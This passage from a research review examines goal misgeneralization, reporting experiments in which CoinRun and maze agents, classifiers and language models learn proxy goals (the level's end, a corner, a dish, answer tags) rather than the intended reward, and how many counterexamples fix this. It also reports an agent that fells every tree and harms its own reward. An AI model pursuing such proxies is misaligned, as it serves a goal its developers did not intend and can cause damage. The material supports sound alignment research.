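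Langosco and colleagues trained agents in mazes with the cheese placed at random inside a square region in the upper right corner, and varied the region's size from 1 to 16. The mazes fit on a grid of 25 by 25 squares, and the training method and length were the same as in CoinRun. The researchers then tested the agents with the cheese anywhere in the maze. Performance improved as the region grew, but the agents kept using location as a proxy until the region was quite large. Langosco and colleagues found it somewhat surprising that the agents still relied on the proxy once it had become imperfect.

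### How often a small region contradicts the corner

The proxy's persistence is more surprising given how imperfect it had become. Ignoring walls, if the cheese is equally likely to be on any square of a c-by-c region, it is in the exact corner in 1/c² of the levels.

| Region size c | Cheese in the exact corner (1/c²) | Cheese elsewhere in the region | Share of a 25 by 25 grid that the region covers |
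|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 100% | 0% | 0.2% |
| 2 | 25% | 75% | 0.6% |
| 5 | 4% | 96% | 4% |
| 10 | 1% | 99% | 16% |
| 15 | 0.4% | 99.6% | 36% |

Allowing the cheese in four squares instead of one raises the share of levels that contradict "go to the exact corner" from 0 to 75 percent. In Cheese in the Corner, about 10 percent was enough when the cheese could land anywhere. Walls change the figures but not the conclusion, because even if two of the four squares were walls, the cheese would be out of the corner half the time.

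Mini, Grietzer and colleagues (2023), in *Understanding and Controlling a Maze-Solving Policy Network*, examined 15 of these networks, one for each region size from 1 to 15. The networks trained with sizes 1 and 2 did not pursue cheese outside the top right 5 by 5 squares. In most of the size 2 network's training levels, the cheese was not in the exact corner, yet the network still did not learn to go to the cheese wherever it was.

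### The proxy that survives

A mouse that walks to the exact corner and stops there does badly when c is 2, but it can fix this by stepping around near the corner until it bumps into the cheese. With a discount factor of 0.999, two extra steps reduce the reward by about 0.2 percent, so training gives the mouse very little reason to look at the cheese.

That reason gets stronger as the region gets larger. Roughly half the squares in these mazes are open, so searching a 5 by 5 region blindly might take up to two dozen extra steps, which would reduce the reward by about 2 percent. In a 15 by 15 region, a blind search could take more than 200 steps and reduce the reward by about a fifth. At that size, a mouse that can see the cheese and walk straight to it has a clear advantage.

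But even a mouse that uses its eyes may not have learned the intended goal. It could have learned the rule "go to the corner area, then look for cheese". The cheese is always in that area during training, so this rule loses little or nothing in any training level, whatever the size of c. The rule fails only when the cheese is somewhere else, which first happens in the test.

A single training set can therefore have very different values of α for different proxies. For "go to the exact corner", α is 1 − 1/c², or 96 percent with a 5 by 5 region, but for "go to the corner area, then look for cheese" it is approximately zero, and longer training will not change that. Widening the region replaces one surviving proxy with another that covers more of the maze.

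It also means that the rising curve Langosco and colleagues found is ambiguous. An agent that strictly followed the corner-area rule would still find the cheese in a full-sized maze whenever the cheese happened to be in its area, which is about 4 percent of the time for a 5 by 5 region and 36 percent for a 15 by 15 one. Its test performance would improve steadily with c, even though it never looked for cheese outside the area it had trained on. Testing whether an agent has learned more than this requires putting the cheese outside that area.

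### A network trained with cheese in a 5 by 5 corner

Mini and colleagues did this for the network with c = 5. They ran it in 10,000 random mazes and kept the 5,239 runs where the cheese was outside the 5 by 5 corner and the mouse had to choose between the cheese and the corner. These mazes have no loops, so only one direct path connects any two squares. The mouse faces a choice if the path to the cheese branches off from the path to the top right corner. The researchers call the square where the paths split the decision square. The selection removed mazes where the mouse would have walked over the cheese on its way to the corner.

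The network reached the cheese in 71.4 percent of these mazes. A mouse that strictly followed the corner-area rule would have missed the cheese in nearly all of them, so this network had learned something broader. But when it failed, it often went toward the top right instead. The percentage also depends on the mix of maze sizes, because some mazes are much smaller than 25 by 25, and in a small maze the cheese cannot be far from the corner.

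To find out when the network went for the cheese, the researchers fitted a logistic regression, a standard method for predicting a yes-or-no outcome from several measurements. Three distances predicted the outcome:

- the straight-line distance from the cheese to the top right square
- the number of steps from the decision square to the cheese
- the straight-line distance from the decision square to the cheese

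The mouse was less likely to reach the cheese when any of these was larger. Together, the three predicted the outcome correctly in 82.4 percent of mazes, compared with 71.4 percent for always guessing that the mouse would succeed. Without the cheese's distance from the corner, accuracy fell to 75.9 percent. Leaving out either of the other two lowered accuracy by less than one percentage point.

This network responded both to the number of steps to the cheese and to how close the cheese was to where it had been during training. That closeness would not affect an agent that was only trying to get its reward soon.

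The network seems to register cheese far from the training corner but to act on it less. Mini and colleagues found that, about halfway through the network, eleven of the 128 channels (grids of numbers computed from the image) tracked the position of the cheese. They took the values of these channels from one maze and put them into the network while it was solving another. When the values came from a maze with cheese near the training corner, in the top right, the mouse headed for that cheese's position. When they came from a maze with cheese in the bottom right, the mouse usually went to the top right anyway.

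In the other networks, the mouse was also less likely to go to the cheese when it was farther from the corner. This held for every region size from 3 to 15, and the effect did not clearly weaken as the region grew. The comparison is rough because it used only one network per size and about 550 mazes for each. For the larger regions, many test mazes also had cheese inside the training region. If a network did well inside that region and badly outside it, distance from the corner would predict failure even if distance had no gradual effect.

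### Why a narrow range was enough in CoinRun

Shah and colleagues got a much better result from a narrow range. Their CoinRun agents trained with coins in the rightmost 20 percent of the level and then collected coins placed anywhere. The experimenters varied the coin's position in steps of 10 percent of the level's length, so this range contained only three positions (80, 90 and 100 percent). The coin was still at the very end in a third of the training levels.

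The result is an average over ten training runs. For each run, Shah and colleagues kept the version of the agent with the highest mean reward during training and tested it on 1,000 episodes.

The shape of the levels probably explains much of the contrast between CoinRun and the maze. A CoinRun agent starts at the far left, so every coin is to its right. If it learns to run right and pick up any coin that comes into view, it will do well wherever the coin is. A mouse with a similar habit would do badly, because the cheese may be down a side branch that it passes long before the corner. To reach it, the mouse would have to leave its usual route early, which training with a small corner region seldom teaches.

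The agent's view of the level may matter too. In CoinRun the picture scrolls with the character, so a coin just ahead looks much the same in the middle of a level as near the end. The maze agent sees the whole maze at once, so cheese in the lower left appears in a part of the image where it never appeared in training. The network's early layers apply the same filters everywhere, but its later layers have separate weights for different parts of the image. Weights that never received a signal from cheese in training could not have learned to respond to it. This would fit the finding that the maze network detects distant cheese but doesn't always act on it, though nobody has tested the explanation directly.

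If these explanations are right, the CoinRun agent may not have fully learned the intended goal either. "Run right and take any coin on the way" works in every level that Shah and colleagues used. Placing a coin to the left of the agent's starting point would distinguish this goal from pursuing coins, because an agent pursuing coins would turn around.

The two ranges are also only partly comparable. A 5 by 5 region spans 20 percent of the maze's width, matching the range of coin positions in CoinRun, but it covers only 4 percent of the maze's area. Ignoring the goal also lowers performance less in CoinRun, because the agent still runs into many of the coins.

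Shah and colleagues also used V-MPO instead of PPO, gave their agent a memory, and trained it on about 100 million levels, a thousand times as many as Langosco and colleagues used. Any of these differences could have helped. Without a study that changes them one at a time, the rightmost-20-percent result is weak evidence that a small range will be enough in another environment.

### Changing the range but not the frequency

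In both of these experiments, a wider range also made counterexamples more frequent. Abdel Sadek and colleagues largely separated the two in Cheese in the Corner. They kept most of the training levels unchanged, with the cheese in the top left corner. In the remaining share α, they placed the cheese at random within a c-by-c region around that corner. The cheese was therefore out of the corner in about

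α × (1 − 1/c²)

of all training levels. This share rises from 0.75α at c = 2 to 0.99α at c = 13, where the region is the whole maze. The range grows enormously while the frequency hardly changes.

After 200 million steps of standard training, the agents had low returns at every region size when the researchers tested them with cheese anywhere in the maze. Range could still matter. The set-up at c = 13 is the same as in the main experiment, where an α of about 10 percent was enough, so α was presumably lower here. If counterexamples are too rare to learn from even when they cover the whole maze, narrowing their range can't reduce returns much further.

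Training methods that select high-regret levels made the restricted counterexamples more common and in some cases produced agents that found cheese throughout the maze. Counterexamples near the corner can therefore sometimes teach an agent to look farther away. But making them more frequent cannot always make up for a very small range, as the maze network trained with c = 2 shows.

Covering the whole maze also doesn't guarantee that an agent will succeed everywhere in it. Abdel Sadek and colleagues tested 122 cheese positions, starting the mouse from the same square each time. Their heat maps show positions where an agent still got low returns, which they call blind spots.

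Missing training data is unlikely to explain all of these blind spots. Training at α = 0.01 included at least 15,600 distinguishing episodes, or about 92 for each of the maze's 169 squares, and α = 0.1 gives more than 900 per square. But the walls and the mouse's starting square changed from level to level during training, so the agent had not trained on the particular routes tested in the heat maps.

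The maps are a small sample because they cover one agent per setting and one maze. The researchers ran each agent for 512 steps per cheese position, and a failed attempt takes 128 steps, so a low score may come from just four attempts. Walls could also have cut off some squares, and every agent would fail there. A low score therefore counts as a blind spot only if another agent can reach the cheese on the same square.

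## Does training on more levels help if the goal stays in the same place?

If the coin is always at the end of the level, extra levels make an agent more skilful but don't train it to prefer the coin to the end of the level. The experiments with randomized coins and cheese all moved the goal object in some training levels. A developer whose agent does badly in new levels is more likely to draw more levels from the same generator than to change the generator.

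The calculation behind Abdel Sadek and colleagues' Theorem 1 shows that a policy that is optimal for the proxy goal loses at most α of the average return in training. When α is zero, the policy loses nothing, whether the agent trains on 100 levels or 100 million.

Training on more levels does help against memorized routes, because a policy that has learned the button presses for 100 levels will probably die in level 101.

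### Level-count curves

Cobbe and colleagues designed CoinRun to measure how many levels an agent needs to train on before its skill carries over to new ones. They trained each agent for 256 million time steps and ran each setting five times, with a new set of levels each time. They compared a small image-processing network of three convolutional layers with a deeper one. The table gives the percentage of levels the agents completed.

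| Training levels | Small network, training levels | Small network, new levels | Deeper network, training levels | Deeper network, new levels |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 99.5 | 66.8 | 99.4 | 66.6 |
| 500 | 97.9 | 70.5 | 99.2 | 80.3 |
| 2,000 | 92.7 | 75.6 | 97.8 | 90.9 |
| 4,000 | 90.2 | 78.4 | 97.7 | 95.9 |
| 8,000 | 88.9 | 84.0 | 98.1 | 97.3 |
| 16,000 | 89.2 | 87.6 | 98.0 | 97.8 |
| Unlimited | 90.9 | 90.0 | 98.1 | 98.3 |

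With 100 training levels, both networks solved almost every level they had seen but only two-thirds of the new ones. For the deeper network, this 33-percentage-point gap shrank to about 2 points at 4,000 levels and almost vanished at 16,000. Other games need more levels. In a maze game where the agent saw only the 9 by 9 patch around it, the gap was still 12 points at 16,000 levels and closed at about 128,000.

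The coin was at the far right in the test levels too, so an agent that had learned to get the coin would have scored the same as one that had learned to reach the end. The curves therefore measure only whether the agent gets to the end alive, which was enough for a study of overfitting.

More generally, training on generated levels can teach an agent only about the features that the generator varies. In *Illuminating Generalization in Deep Reinforcement Learning through Procedural Level Generation*, Justesen, Khalifa and colleagues (2018) trained agents on generated levels of several games and tested them on levels designed by people. The agents' performance on those levels depended heavily on the design of the generator.

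### Millions of levels and still the wrong goal

Langosco and colleagues trained their coin agent on 100,000 levels, far more than the deeper network needed in the curves above. The agent still ran past moved coins, so the researchers concluded that "diversity of a different sort is needed". In Abdel Sadek and colleagues' maze experiments, standard training with α at zero gave the mouse a new maze in every episode, over 1.5 million in all, and the mouse still went to the corner.

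Even with many training levels, the two parts of the agent's network, the actor and the critic, learned different wrong goals. When Langosco and colleagues made the end wall of CoinRun passable, their agent ran straight through it in all 114 cases, although the critic's prediction was highest just before the wall, where the coin used to be. The actor had learned to move right, while the critic had learned to value the wall. In training, moving right led to the wall and the wall was next to the coin, so neither part had to be corrected.

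The same thing can happen with two features of a single object. Brown and Young trained agents to reach an object of one colour and one shape, such as a red cross, in a new 8 by 8 maze every episode. Each agent trained for three million steps, with at most 200 per episode, so it saw at least 15,000 mazes, but it could not tell from any of them whether the colour or the shape mattered. When the researchers later gave the agents a choice of other objects, the agents tended to follow shape more than colour. This preference must have come from the network and the training algorithm.

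*Spurious Tool Use* (2026) describes a similar confusion in agents that call software tools. In training, factual questions came with a pair of answer tags and usually needed a web search, while mathematics questions needed a Python interpreter. When the tags appeared on a mathematics question, the agent searched the web. More factual questions with the same tags would only have repeated the pairing of tags and web search.

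### Clearer features, same goal

Another argument for more levels is that they change what the network represents. In *Understanding RL Vision*, Hilton, Cammarata and colleagues (2020) studied a CoinRun agent trained for about 2 billion time steps, with a newly generated level each episode. They used attribution, which divides the critic's prediction among the things in the image, to see what raised or lowered it. One feature in the network responded strongly to coins, and coins usually raised the prediction.

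The researchers proposed a "diversity hypothesis", which says that features people can interpret tend to arise if and only if the training data are diverse enough at the relevant level of abstraction. To test it, they trained two agents for each of seven different numbers of levels. Two researchers then judged how many of each agent's features made sense. The figures below are averages over the two agents, and those in the last column are also averaged over the two judges.

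| Training levels | New levels completed | Features judged interpretable |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 63% | 20% |
| 300 | 67% | 13% |
| 1,000 | 74% | 14% |
| 3,000 | 90% | 35% |
| 10,000 | 97% | 68% |
| 30,000 | 99% | 85% |
| 100,000 | 99% | 84% |

Interpretability rose with skill, mostly between 1,000 and 30,000 training levels. An agent trained on only 100 levels seemed to have memorized how long each level lasted, and its features picked out irrelevant background objects. But the scores are subjective. The judges could partly guess how many levels an agent had trained on, they disagreed widely about some agents, and they stopped once they thought the trend was clear. Hilton and colleagues call the hypothesis "highly unproven".

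Even if it is true, we can infer little from it about goals. Only the layout varied in CoinRun, and the interpretable features detected objects in the layout, but a network may detect coins well and still not steer towards them.

Hilton and colleagues give a toy example that shows why attribution cannot settle the matter. Suppose the critic's prediction should rise by 2 percentage points when the end of the level comes into view, with its coin and its long wall. If c is the coin's contribution and w the wall's, training requires only that

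c + w = 2.

The network could use c = 1 and w = 1, or c = 3 and w = −1. Every new level with the coin beside the wall gives the same equation. A level where the coin appears without the wall would give an equation for c alone.

The researchers checked some of their other findings by editing the network. When they removed its response to buzzsaws, the share of levels in which a buzzsaw killed the agent rose from 0.37 to 12.76 percent, so the feature clearly affected behaviour. They made a similar edit for enemies moving left, but reported none for coins. Removing the response to coins might not have changed the results in ordinary levels, because an agent that runs right reaches the coin whether or not it recognizes coins.

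jbkjr and Langosco ran the more telling test by putting the published agent into levels with moved coins. It ignored them unless it happened to run into one. At a rough 128 steps per attempt, that agent had trained on some 16 million levels. The attribution changed as well: once the coin was away from the end, it generally no longer raised the critic's prediction. Langosco and colleagues later compared 950 images from their own agent's levels, with and without a visible coin, and found that the coin made no discernible difference to the prediction at any stage of a level.

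In a comment on the 2021 post, Jacob Hilton agreed with the main conclusion, writing that the agent was clearly trying to reach the end of the level. He had doubts about what the attribution test showed inside the network, but these did not affect the behavioural result. jbkjr and Langosco had used the moved-coin levels both to choose which features to display and to measure their influence, so a coin feature could have dropped off the display because its influence had weakened, even if it was still in the network. It was also unclear whether the feature responded less to coins in strange places or the critic gave its response less weight. Hilton suspected a mixture of both.

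### Can more levels make things worse?

More levels can increase the number of wrong-goal failures, because an agent has to survive to the end of a level before it can fail in this way. Suppose that 40 percent of moved coins lie off the path of an agent that runs right, and that Hilton and colleagues' completion rates carry over to levels with moved coins. The agents trained on 100 levels would then reach the end without the coin in about

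0.63 × 0.40 ≈ 25 percent

of levels, and those trained on 100,000 levels in about 40 percent. They would also collect more coins, in roughly 59 percent of levels instead of 38. Judged by wrong-goal failures alone, the extra levels look harmful, but judged by reward they are an improvement.

In CoinRun, an agent that misses the coin loses only the reward for it. In other environments, pursuing the wrong goal does damage, and a more skilled agent does more of it. The agent that followed a misleading partner through the coloured spheres scored worse than if it had done nothing. Shah and colleagues also trained an agent that earned reward by chopping trees, which grew back faster when more of them were standing. At first the agent was so clumsy that chopping faster was always an improvement. As its skill grew, it felled every tree in most copies of the environment, and its reward stayed near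 zero for a long time before it learned to leave some standing. In a version where trees could not regrow once all of them were gone, the agent still felled them all and could not recover.

Shah and colleagues did not vary the number of levels in that experiment, so it supports only the part of the argument about skill. Abdel Sadek and colleagues, citing Ngo and colleagues, make the general point that a technique could worsen outcomes if it makes capabilities more robust without preventing goal misgeneralization.

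An agent needs skill to pursue the intended goal, so training on fewer levels doesn't solve the problem. Cobbe and colleagues built a harder variant of CoinRun with several coins scattered across platforms, where running to one end is a poor strategy. An agent earned 1 for each coin and a bonus of 9 for collecting them all. After 2 billion time steps, agents trained on 100 levels averaged 14.0 in those levels but only 2.2 in new ones, while agents trained on unlimited levels averaged 15.9 in new ones. Scattering the coins did not help much when there were so few levels that an agent could memorize the coins' locations.

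### Varying the two separately

No experiment published in 2025 or 2026 appears to vary the number of levels and α independently. The studies that varied the number of levels kept the coin at the end of each level, and those that varied α didn't change the supply of levels.

An experiment could train CoinRun agents on 100, 1,000, 10,000 and 100,000 levels, with α at 0, 1, 10 and 100 percent for each count. Training length and placement range would stay the same. Every agent would play new levels with moved coins, and the experimenters would count how often it got the coin, reached the end without it, or died or got stuck. If the argument above is right, more levels at α = 0 should reduce deaths without making the agents seek out the coin.

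The other settings would test whether the number of different distinguishing levels matters more than how often the agent meets them. A set of 10,000 levels at α = 10 percent and a set of 100,000 at 1 percent both contain 1,000 distinguishing levels, but the agent meets them about ten times as often in the smaller set. If the two agents did equally well, the number would seem to matter most. If the agent trained on the smaller set did better, frequency would matter more. Differences in skill should hardly affect the comparison, since Hilton and colleagues' agents already completed 97 percent of new levels after training on 10,000.

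More levels might also lower the α that an agent needs, though nobody has tested this. If varied layouts give the network a reliable coin detector, a few counterexamples may be enough to connect the detector to the agent's actions, whereas an agent trained on 100 levels would have to learn to recognize coins first.

With five runs per setting, the experiment would need 80 runs, which would take about 12.5 days on eight V100s at Langosco and colleagues' speed. The α = 0 part may need no new training, because Hilton and colleagues published the weights of the agents they trained on different numbers of levels. Someone would only have to run those agents in Hilton and colleagues' version of CoinRun with the coins moved.

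## Why do some proxies need more counterexamples than others?

The best-tested reason is salience, or how easily a network picks up a feature from its input, regardless of how well that feature predicts reward. When the proxy is easier to detect than the intended goal, an agent usually needs more counterexamples to learn that goal.

A proxy may also need more counterexamples if it uses simpler features than the intended goal, or if it is denser, meaning that it gives the agent something to aim for more often. Langosco and colleagues expect agents to learn such proxies, and they draw an analogy to human evolution, which selected people for having descendants but produced people who care more about food and love. An agent may also favor a proxy because it is easier to act on or because the agent learned it earlier. Experiments have tested the effects of salience and learning order, but no study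 appears to have isolated density or ease of action in an agent with the wrong goal.

### Extra copies of the dish

The cleanest test of salience comes from Cheese on a Dish. The agent receives each maze as a stack of grids, called channels. One channel marks the walls, another the mouse and another the cheese. Abdel Sadek and colleagues wrote the dish's position into D identical channels. The copies add no information, but they make the dish more prominent. With only one dish channel, the cheese and the dish would be equally prominent to an untrained network.

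The main experiments used D = 6, which gave the threshold of about 1 percent. The researchers then varied D and trained new agents for the same 200 million steps. With D = 1, standard training was somewhat robust to goal misgeneralization even at small α. Adding channels made it significantly more vulnerable. The mazes, rewards and supply of counterexamples did not depend on D, so the difference must have come from how the input represented the dish.

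A small calculation shows why copies could matter so much. Suppose a network multiplies each channel at a square by a weight, adds the results, and moves toward the square with the highest total. The weights start at zero, and training raises them until the square with the cheese and the dish scores 1. In ordinary levels the cheese channel and the D dish channels are identical, so each gets a weight of 1/(D + 1). When the cheese and the dish are on different squares, the dish scores D/(D + 1) and the cheese scores 1/(D + 1).

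With D = 1, the dish and the cheese both score 1/2, and a few counterexamples can decide between them. With D = 6, the dish scores 6/7 and the cheese 1/7, so the counterexamples have to reverse a strong preference for the dish. This is only a rough guide, because the real network has many layers and starts from random weights.

Changing D had little effect on how well the methods that select high-regret levels performed, or on how often they selected distinguishing levels. The agents could therefore learn to prefer the cheese to a very prominent dish if they saw enough counterexamples.

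The corner may have needed about ten times as many distinguishing levels as the six-channel dish because it is easier to act on. It is always in the same place, so a mouse can get there by favouring moves up and left and finding its way around walls. A mouse that seeks the dish has to locate an object in each new maze, just as it would for the cheese. Input copies can't explain the difference, since the corner has no channel of its own.

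### Easy features and reliable features

Classifiers show the same effect in more tightly controlled experiments. In *On the Foundations of Shortcut Learning*, Hermann, Mobahi and colleagues (2023) separated a feature's predictivity (how reliably it indicates the correct label) from its availability, which is close to what salience means here. They generated data with a core feature that was right 90 percent of the time and a shortcut feature that was at most as reliable, then magnified the shortcut's contribution to the input.

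When the two features were equally reliable, the networks relied more on the magnified one. With enough magnification, they preferred the shortcut even when it was less reliable. The researchers count copying a feature as magnification. On their scale, six copies of the dish magnify it by √6, or about 2.4, because a vector with six equal entries is √6 times as long as a vector with only one of them.

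The bias towards a shortcut also depends on the network. Linear networks showed little bias, but adding a single nonlinear hidden layer created one, and deeper networks were more biased. In an image version, the colours of a circle and a square each helped predict the label. ResNet-18, a standard image classifier, relied more on the larger object's colour, even when it was the less reliable predictor.

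Hermann and colleagues' results show that a network can keep using a proxy that the data often contradict. We can't take a threshold for agents from these results, because the researchers measured how far each network relied on the shortcut, not how many counterexamples it would have needed to stop. Their core feature was also wrong in a tenth of the examples, whereas the coin in CoinRun always brings the reward.

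### Varying the evidence and the difficulty together

*Predicting Inductive Biases of Pre-Trained Models* (Lovering, Jha and colleagues, 2021) came closer to a dose-response test. The researchers trained a small network to classify sequences of ten numbers. The misleading feature was always the presence of the number 2, while the feature that determined the label ranged across tasks from very easy to very hard to detect.

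At first, each of the 200,000 training sequences contained both features or neither. The researchers then replaced 0, 0.1, 1, 5, 10, 20 or 50 percent of the sequences with counterexamples, which contained a 2 but not the true feature.

Minimum description length measures how hard a feature is to learn. It is the number of bits needed to send someone the feature's labels if both sides can train a classifier on the labels already sent. If the classifier learns the feature quickly, it predicts most of the remaining labels, so few bits are needed.

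| True feature | Description length (thousands of bits) |
|---|---|
| The sequence contains a 1 | 0.29 |
| The first two numbers are the same | 175.74 |
| Two neighbouring numbers are the same | 242.20 |
| The first and last numbers are the same | 397.64 |

Labels for the number 2 took about 400 bits to send. The two hardest features took more than the 200,000 bits needed to send 200,000 yes-or-no labels without a classifier, because classifiers trained on the early labels overfitted and made confident mistakes on the later ones.

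When the true feature was the presence of a 1, the network made no errors at a counterexample rate of 0.1 percent, or 200 sequences. When it had to compare the first and last numbers, it was still misled when counterexamples made up a large part of the training data. Between these extremes, the network needed more counterexamples when the true feature was harder relative to the misleading one. Lovering and colleagues also found strong correlations between this relative difficulty and the required counterexample rate in language models that they trained to recognize grammatical sentences, using 20 datasets that paired different true and misleading features.

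Cruz, Pona and colleagues (2023) repeated the test with rewards instead of labels in *Reinforcement Learning Fine-tuning of Language Models is Biased Towards More Extractable Features*. They used PPO to train GPT-2, a small language model, to continue film reviews. The reward was higher for positive text when the prompt contained a target feature, and for negative text when it did not. In one task, the target feature was a rating above 6 out of 10, and the misleading feature was the word "review" before the rating.

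For the easiest targets, the model earned high rewards on counterexamples even when it had seen none in training. With the same model and algorithm, three progressively harder tasks required counterexample rates of 1, 5 and 50 percent.

The 50 percent figure is somewhat doubtful because the model may have dropped the proxy without learning the intended goal. Every counterexample in this study called for negative text, so a model that always wrote negatively would score perfectly on them. In the hardest task, the reward fell sharply on prompts that contained both features, and Cruz and colleagues suggested that the model had learned to always write negatively. At a rate of 50 percent, only a quarter of the training prompts contained the target, so this strategy was right for the other three-quarters.

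The training data also contained no examples of the target without the misleading feature. When the researchers tested prompts of this kind, more counterexamples clearly helped in the rating task but not in most of the others. A maze with the cheese away from the corner is a more informative counterexample, because the agent sees both an empty corner and cheese somewhere else.

### How an easy feature holds back a harder one

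Researchers often explain these preferences by simplicity bias, the tendency of neural networks to learn simple functions of their input before complicated ones. Hermann and colleagues review earlier work in which networks sometimes used a feature with a simple, linear relation to the label instead of a more reliable feature with a nonlinear relation.

Once a network has learned the easy feature, training also pushes it less towards learning the other. Gradients determine how training changes each weight, and they are small when the network already gets most answers right. Pezeshki and colleagues analysed this effect, known as gradient starvation, in 2021.

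For a simple classifier, one can work out how small. Suppose it relies only on a proxy that gives the right answer in a share 1 − α of the training examples. With cross-entropy, the usual training loss, each example pushes on the network in proportion to the probability the network assigns to the wrong answer. The proxy's weight stops changing when the classifier trusts the proxy with probability 1 − α. At that point, the average push towards the intended feature is

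(1 − α) × α + α × (1 − α) = 2α(1 − α).

The first term comes from ordinary examples, where the classifier gives the wrong answer a probability of α. The second comes from counterexamples, which are rare but push hard because the classifier is confidently wrong on them. The combined push was 0.5 before training, when the classifier was guessing. It falls to 0.18 at α = 0.1, to about 0.002 at α = 0.001, and to zero at α = 0.

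If the intended feature is also hard to detect, each counterexample improves the classifier less. This compounds the effect of rarity, so a feature that takes ten times as long to learn needs roughly ten times as many counterexamples in the same training time, as long as α is small. PPO works differently, but it can have a similar problem. Once the critic correctly predicts the reward for going to the corner, ordinary levels produce little prediction error and barely change the actor.

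### Goals learned earlier

The order of training can create a similar advantage for a proxy. Brown and Young trained each of their maze agents to reach one coloured shape, then trained copies on a second object. Their main analysis covers 108 agents, 12 trained on one object and 96 trained on two in sequence. They tested each agent on all 276 pairs of 24 objects, with 100 episodes per pair, and recorded which object it reached first.

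Training did not specify how the agents should choose between two objects, but their choices were fairly consistent. A single score for each object, fitted separately for each agent, predicted which object the agent preferred in about 90 percent of the pairs not used for fitting.

Preferences from the first training stage persisted after the second, even when the two goals had no features in common. When the goals shared a feature, the second stage strengthened the agent's preference for it, and the agent learned much less about the new feature. An agent trained on a red diamond and then on a red cross had a stronger preference for red than before, but a much weaker preference for crosses than an agent trained only on a red cross. Psychologists call the same effect in animals "blocking". An animal that already expects food when a light comes on learns little about a sound that later accompanies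 the light.

To predict such preferences, Brown and Young built a model called latent policy gradients. It replaces the agent's 4.8 million parameters with ten numbers, w. An object's value is v = φ · Sw, where φ lists the object's colour and shape, and S is a matrix that describes how salient the features are and how much the network confuses them. The probability of going to the goal, as opposed to reaching nothing, is π = eᵛ/(1 + eᵛ). The model simulates training by adjusting w to increase

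J = π + τh(π),

where h(π) is the entropy of the choice, which is largest when π is one half. The second term keeps the simulated agent from becoming perfectly reliable. J is highest when v = 1/τ, and the fitted τ of 0.698 puts this at about 1.43, or a success rate of 81 percent.

Each simulated training stage therefore raises the goal's value to 1.43. The model divides the increase between colour and shape according to the matrix SSᵀ. Its diagonal entries, which act as learning speeds, are 4.516 for red and 8.882 for cross, and the entry that links the two is −0.414.

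With the fitted starting point, a red cross has a value of −1.38 before training, so its value must rise by 2.82. Red's share of the rise is

2.82 × (4.516 − 0.414) / (4.516 + 8.882 − 2 × 0.414) ≈ 0.92,

and the cross shape gets the remaining 1.90. The same calculation for a red diamond, followed by a red cross, reproduces blocking.

| Feature | Value before training | After red cross only | After red diamond only | After red diamond, then red cross |
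|---|---|---|---|---|
| Red | −1.11 | −0.19 | 0.67 | 1.15 |
| Cross | −0.27 | 1.63 | −0.71 | 0.28 |
| Diamond | −0.65 | −0.75 | 0.76 | 0.71 |

When the second stage begins, the value of red is already high, so the red cross needs a smaller rise to reach 1.43. The cross shape ends at 0.28 instead of 1.63.

Brown and Young fitted a model with one set of 57 parameters to 298 agents, each from a single training run. Of these, 190 had trained with the same or similar goals but sometimes had a second, unrewarded object in the maze. The model predicted the preferred object in 79 to 88 percent of clear-cut pairs, depending on how Brown and Young treated episodes where the agent reached neither object. A version that ignored the order of the training stages did almost as well, with an average error of 0.1534 against 0.1513, so order has a real but fairly small effect on the overall pattern of preferences.

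These experiments varied the sequence of goals, not α. They suggest that an agent that has already learned to go to the corner may be slow to learn about cheese, but they don't show how many distinguishing levels it would need to overcome the habit. Learning order may have mattered less in the standard cheese and coin experiments, because counterexamples were probably present from the start.

### Shape in one maze, colour in another

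Brown and Young's agents preferred shape to colour only on average. The fitted learning speed for diamonds was 3.5, lower than for red or blue, and the agent trained on a red diamond preferred red objects to diamonds. Black had the lowest speed of any colour, at 1.6, perhaps because the maze walls were also black.

Langosco and colleagues had found the opposite preference in their own maze. They trained an agent to reach a yellow diagonal line, then let it choose between a red line and a yellow gem. In mazes where it could reach the gem without crossing the line, it went to the gem 89 percent of the time (n = 102).

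The two results don't contradict each other, because the networks, the shapes and the colours all differed. The way computers store colour could also matter. An image has separate red, green and blue channels, and yellow is a mixture of red and green. A network that finds the yellow line through the green channel will detect a yellow gem but may miss a red line. It would seem to follow colour rather than shape, but that could change if the line were green. Brown and Young's red and blue objects each used a single channel.

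A developer therefore has to measure the salience of "shape" or "colour" for their own network and input encoding, rather than look it up in a previous study. Earlier training can also change this salience. *Learning Which Features Matter* (2020) fine-tuned language models on data that supported a grammatical rule and a superficial one equally well. The models could learn to prefer the grammatical rule from pretraining, the initial general training on text, but only with a lot of data.

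The training mixture can affect the measurement too. In *Shortcut Features as Top Eigenfunctions of NTK* (2026), the measured availability of a misleading feature rose as its correlation with the true label increased. A value measured at α = 0.1 may therefore underestimate availability at α = 0.001. In that paper, the measure could also miss a shortcut if the network learned another one sooner.

### Does a small gap in complexity mean few counterexamples?

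Several results fit the conjecture that a few counterexamples are always enough when the intended goal is only slightly more complex than the proxy, but they don't establish it. In Lovering and colleagues' easiest task, the true and misleading features were equally simple, and a counterexample rate of 0.1 percent was enough. In the dish task, which had the lowest threshold of the three grid worlds, the cheese and the dish are both objects that a mouse has to find.

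CoinRun seems to count against the idea that a proxy needs more counterexamples when it is much easier to learn than the intended goal. An agent can run right without recognizing a coin, but to pursue coins it has to spot them and reach them among obstacles. That difference in difficulty looks at least as large as the one between going to a corner and finding cheese. Yet randomizing the coin's position in 2 percent of levels removed most of the wrong-goal behaviour, while it took about 10 percent to do the same for the corner proxy.

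One could defend the conjecture by defining the gap as what the agent still has to learn. The CoinRun agent may already have responded weakly to coins, and it could keep running right and add short detours. If so, it had only something fairly simple left to learn, even if the whole task was not simple. By contrast, a mouse that has learned to go to the corner must often set off in a different direction from the start.

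This defence is reasonable, but researchers who choose the measure of complexity after they know the threshold can make almost any result fit. Lovering and colleagues avoided this problem by using a measure that didn't depend on how the network behaved when the features conflicted. A similar test for agents could measure how quickly a small classifier learns to locate the coin, the end wall, the cheese and the dish from the agent's input, then use the results to predict the thresholds in advance.

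Even a good measure of complexity would probably not be enough to predict how many counterexamples an agent needs. One would also have to know how often the agent reaches the intended goal by chance and how much reward it loses by following the proxy. A CoinRun agent is more likely to reach the coin by chance than a mouse in a maze is to reach the cheese, and hoarding keys may lose less reward than missing the cheese.

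## Do image and text classifiers show the same pattern?

Image and text classifiers show broadly the same pattern. They tend to follow a misleading feature when counterexamples are rare, and usually rely on it less as counterexamples become more common. But a classifier can also memorize its counterexamples one by one, so the percentages don't carry over directly to agents.

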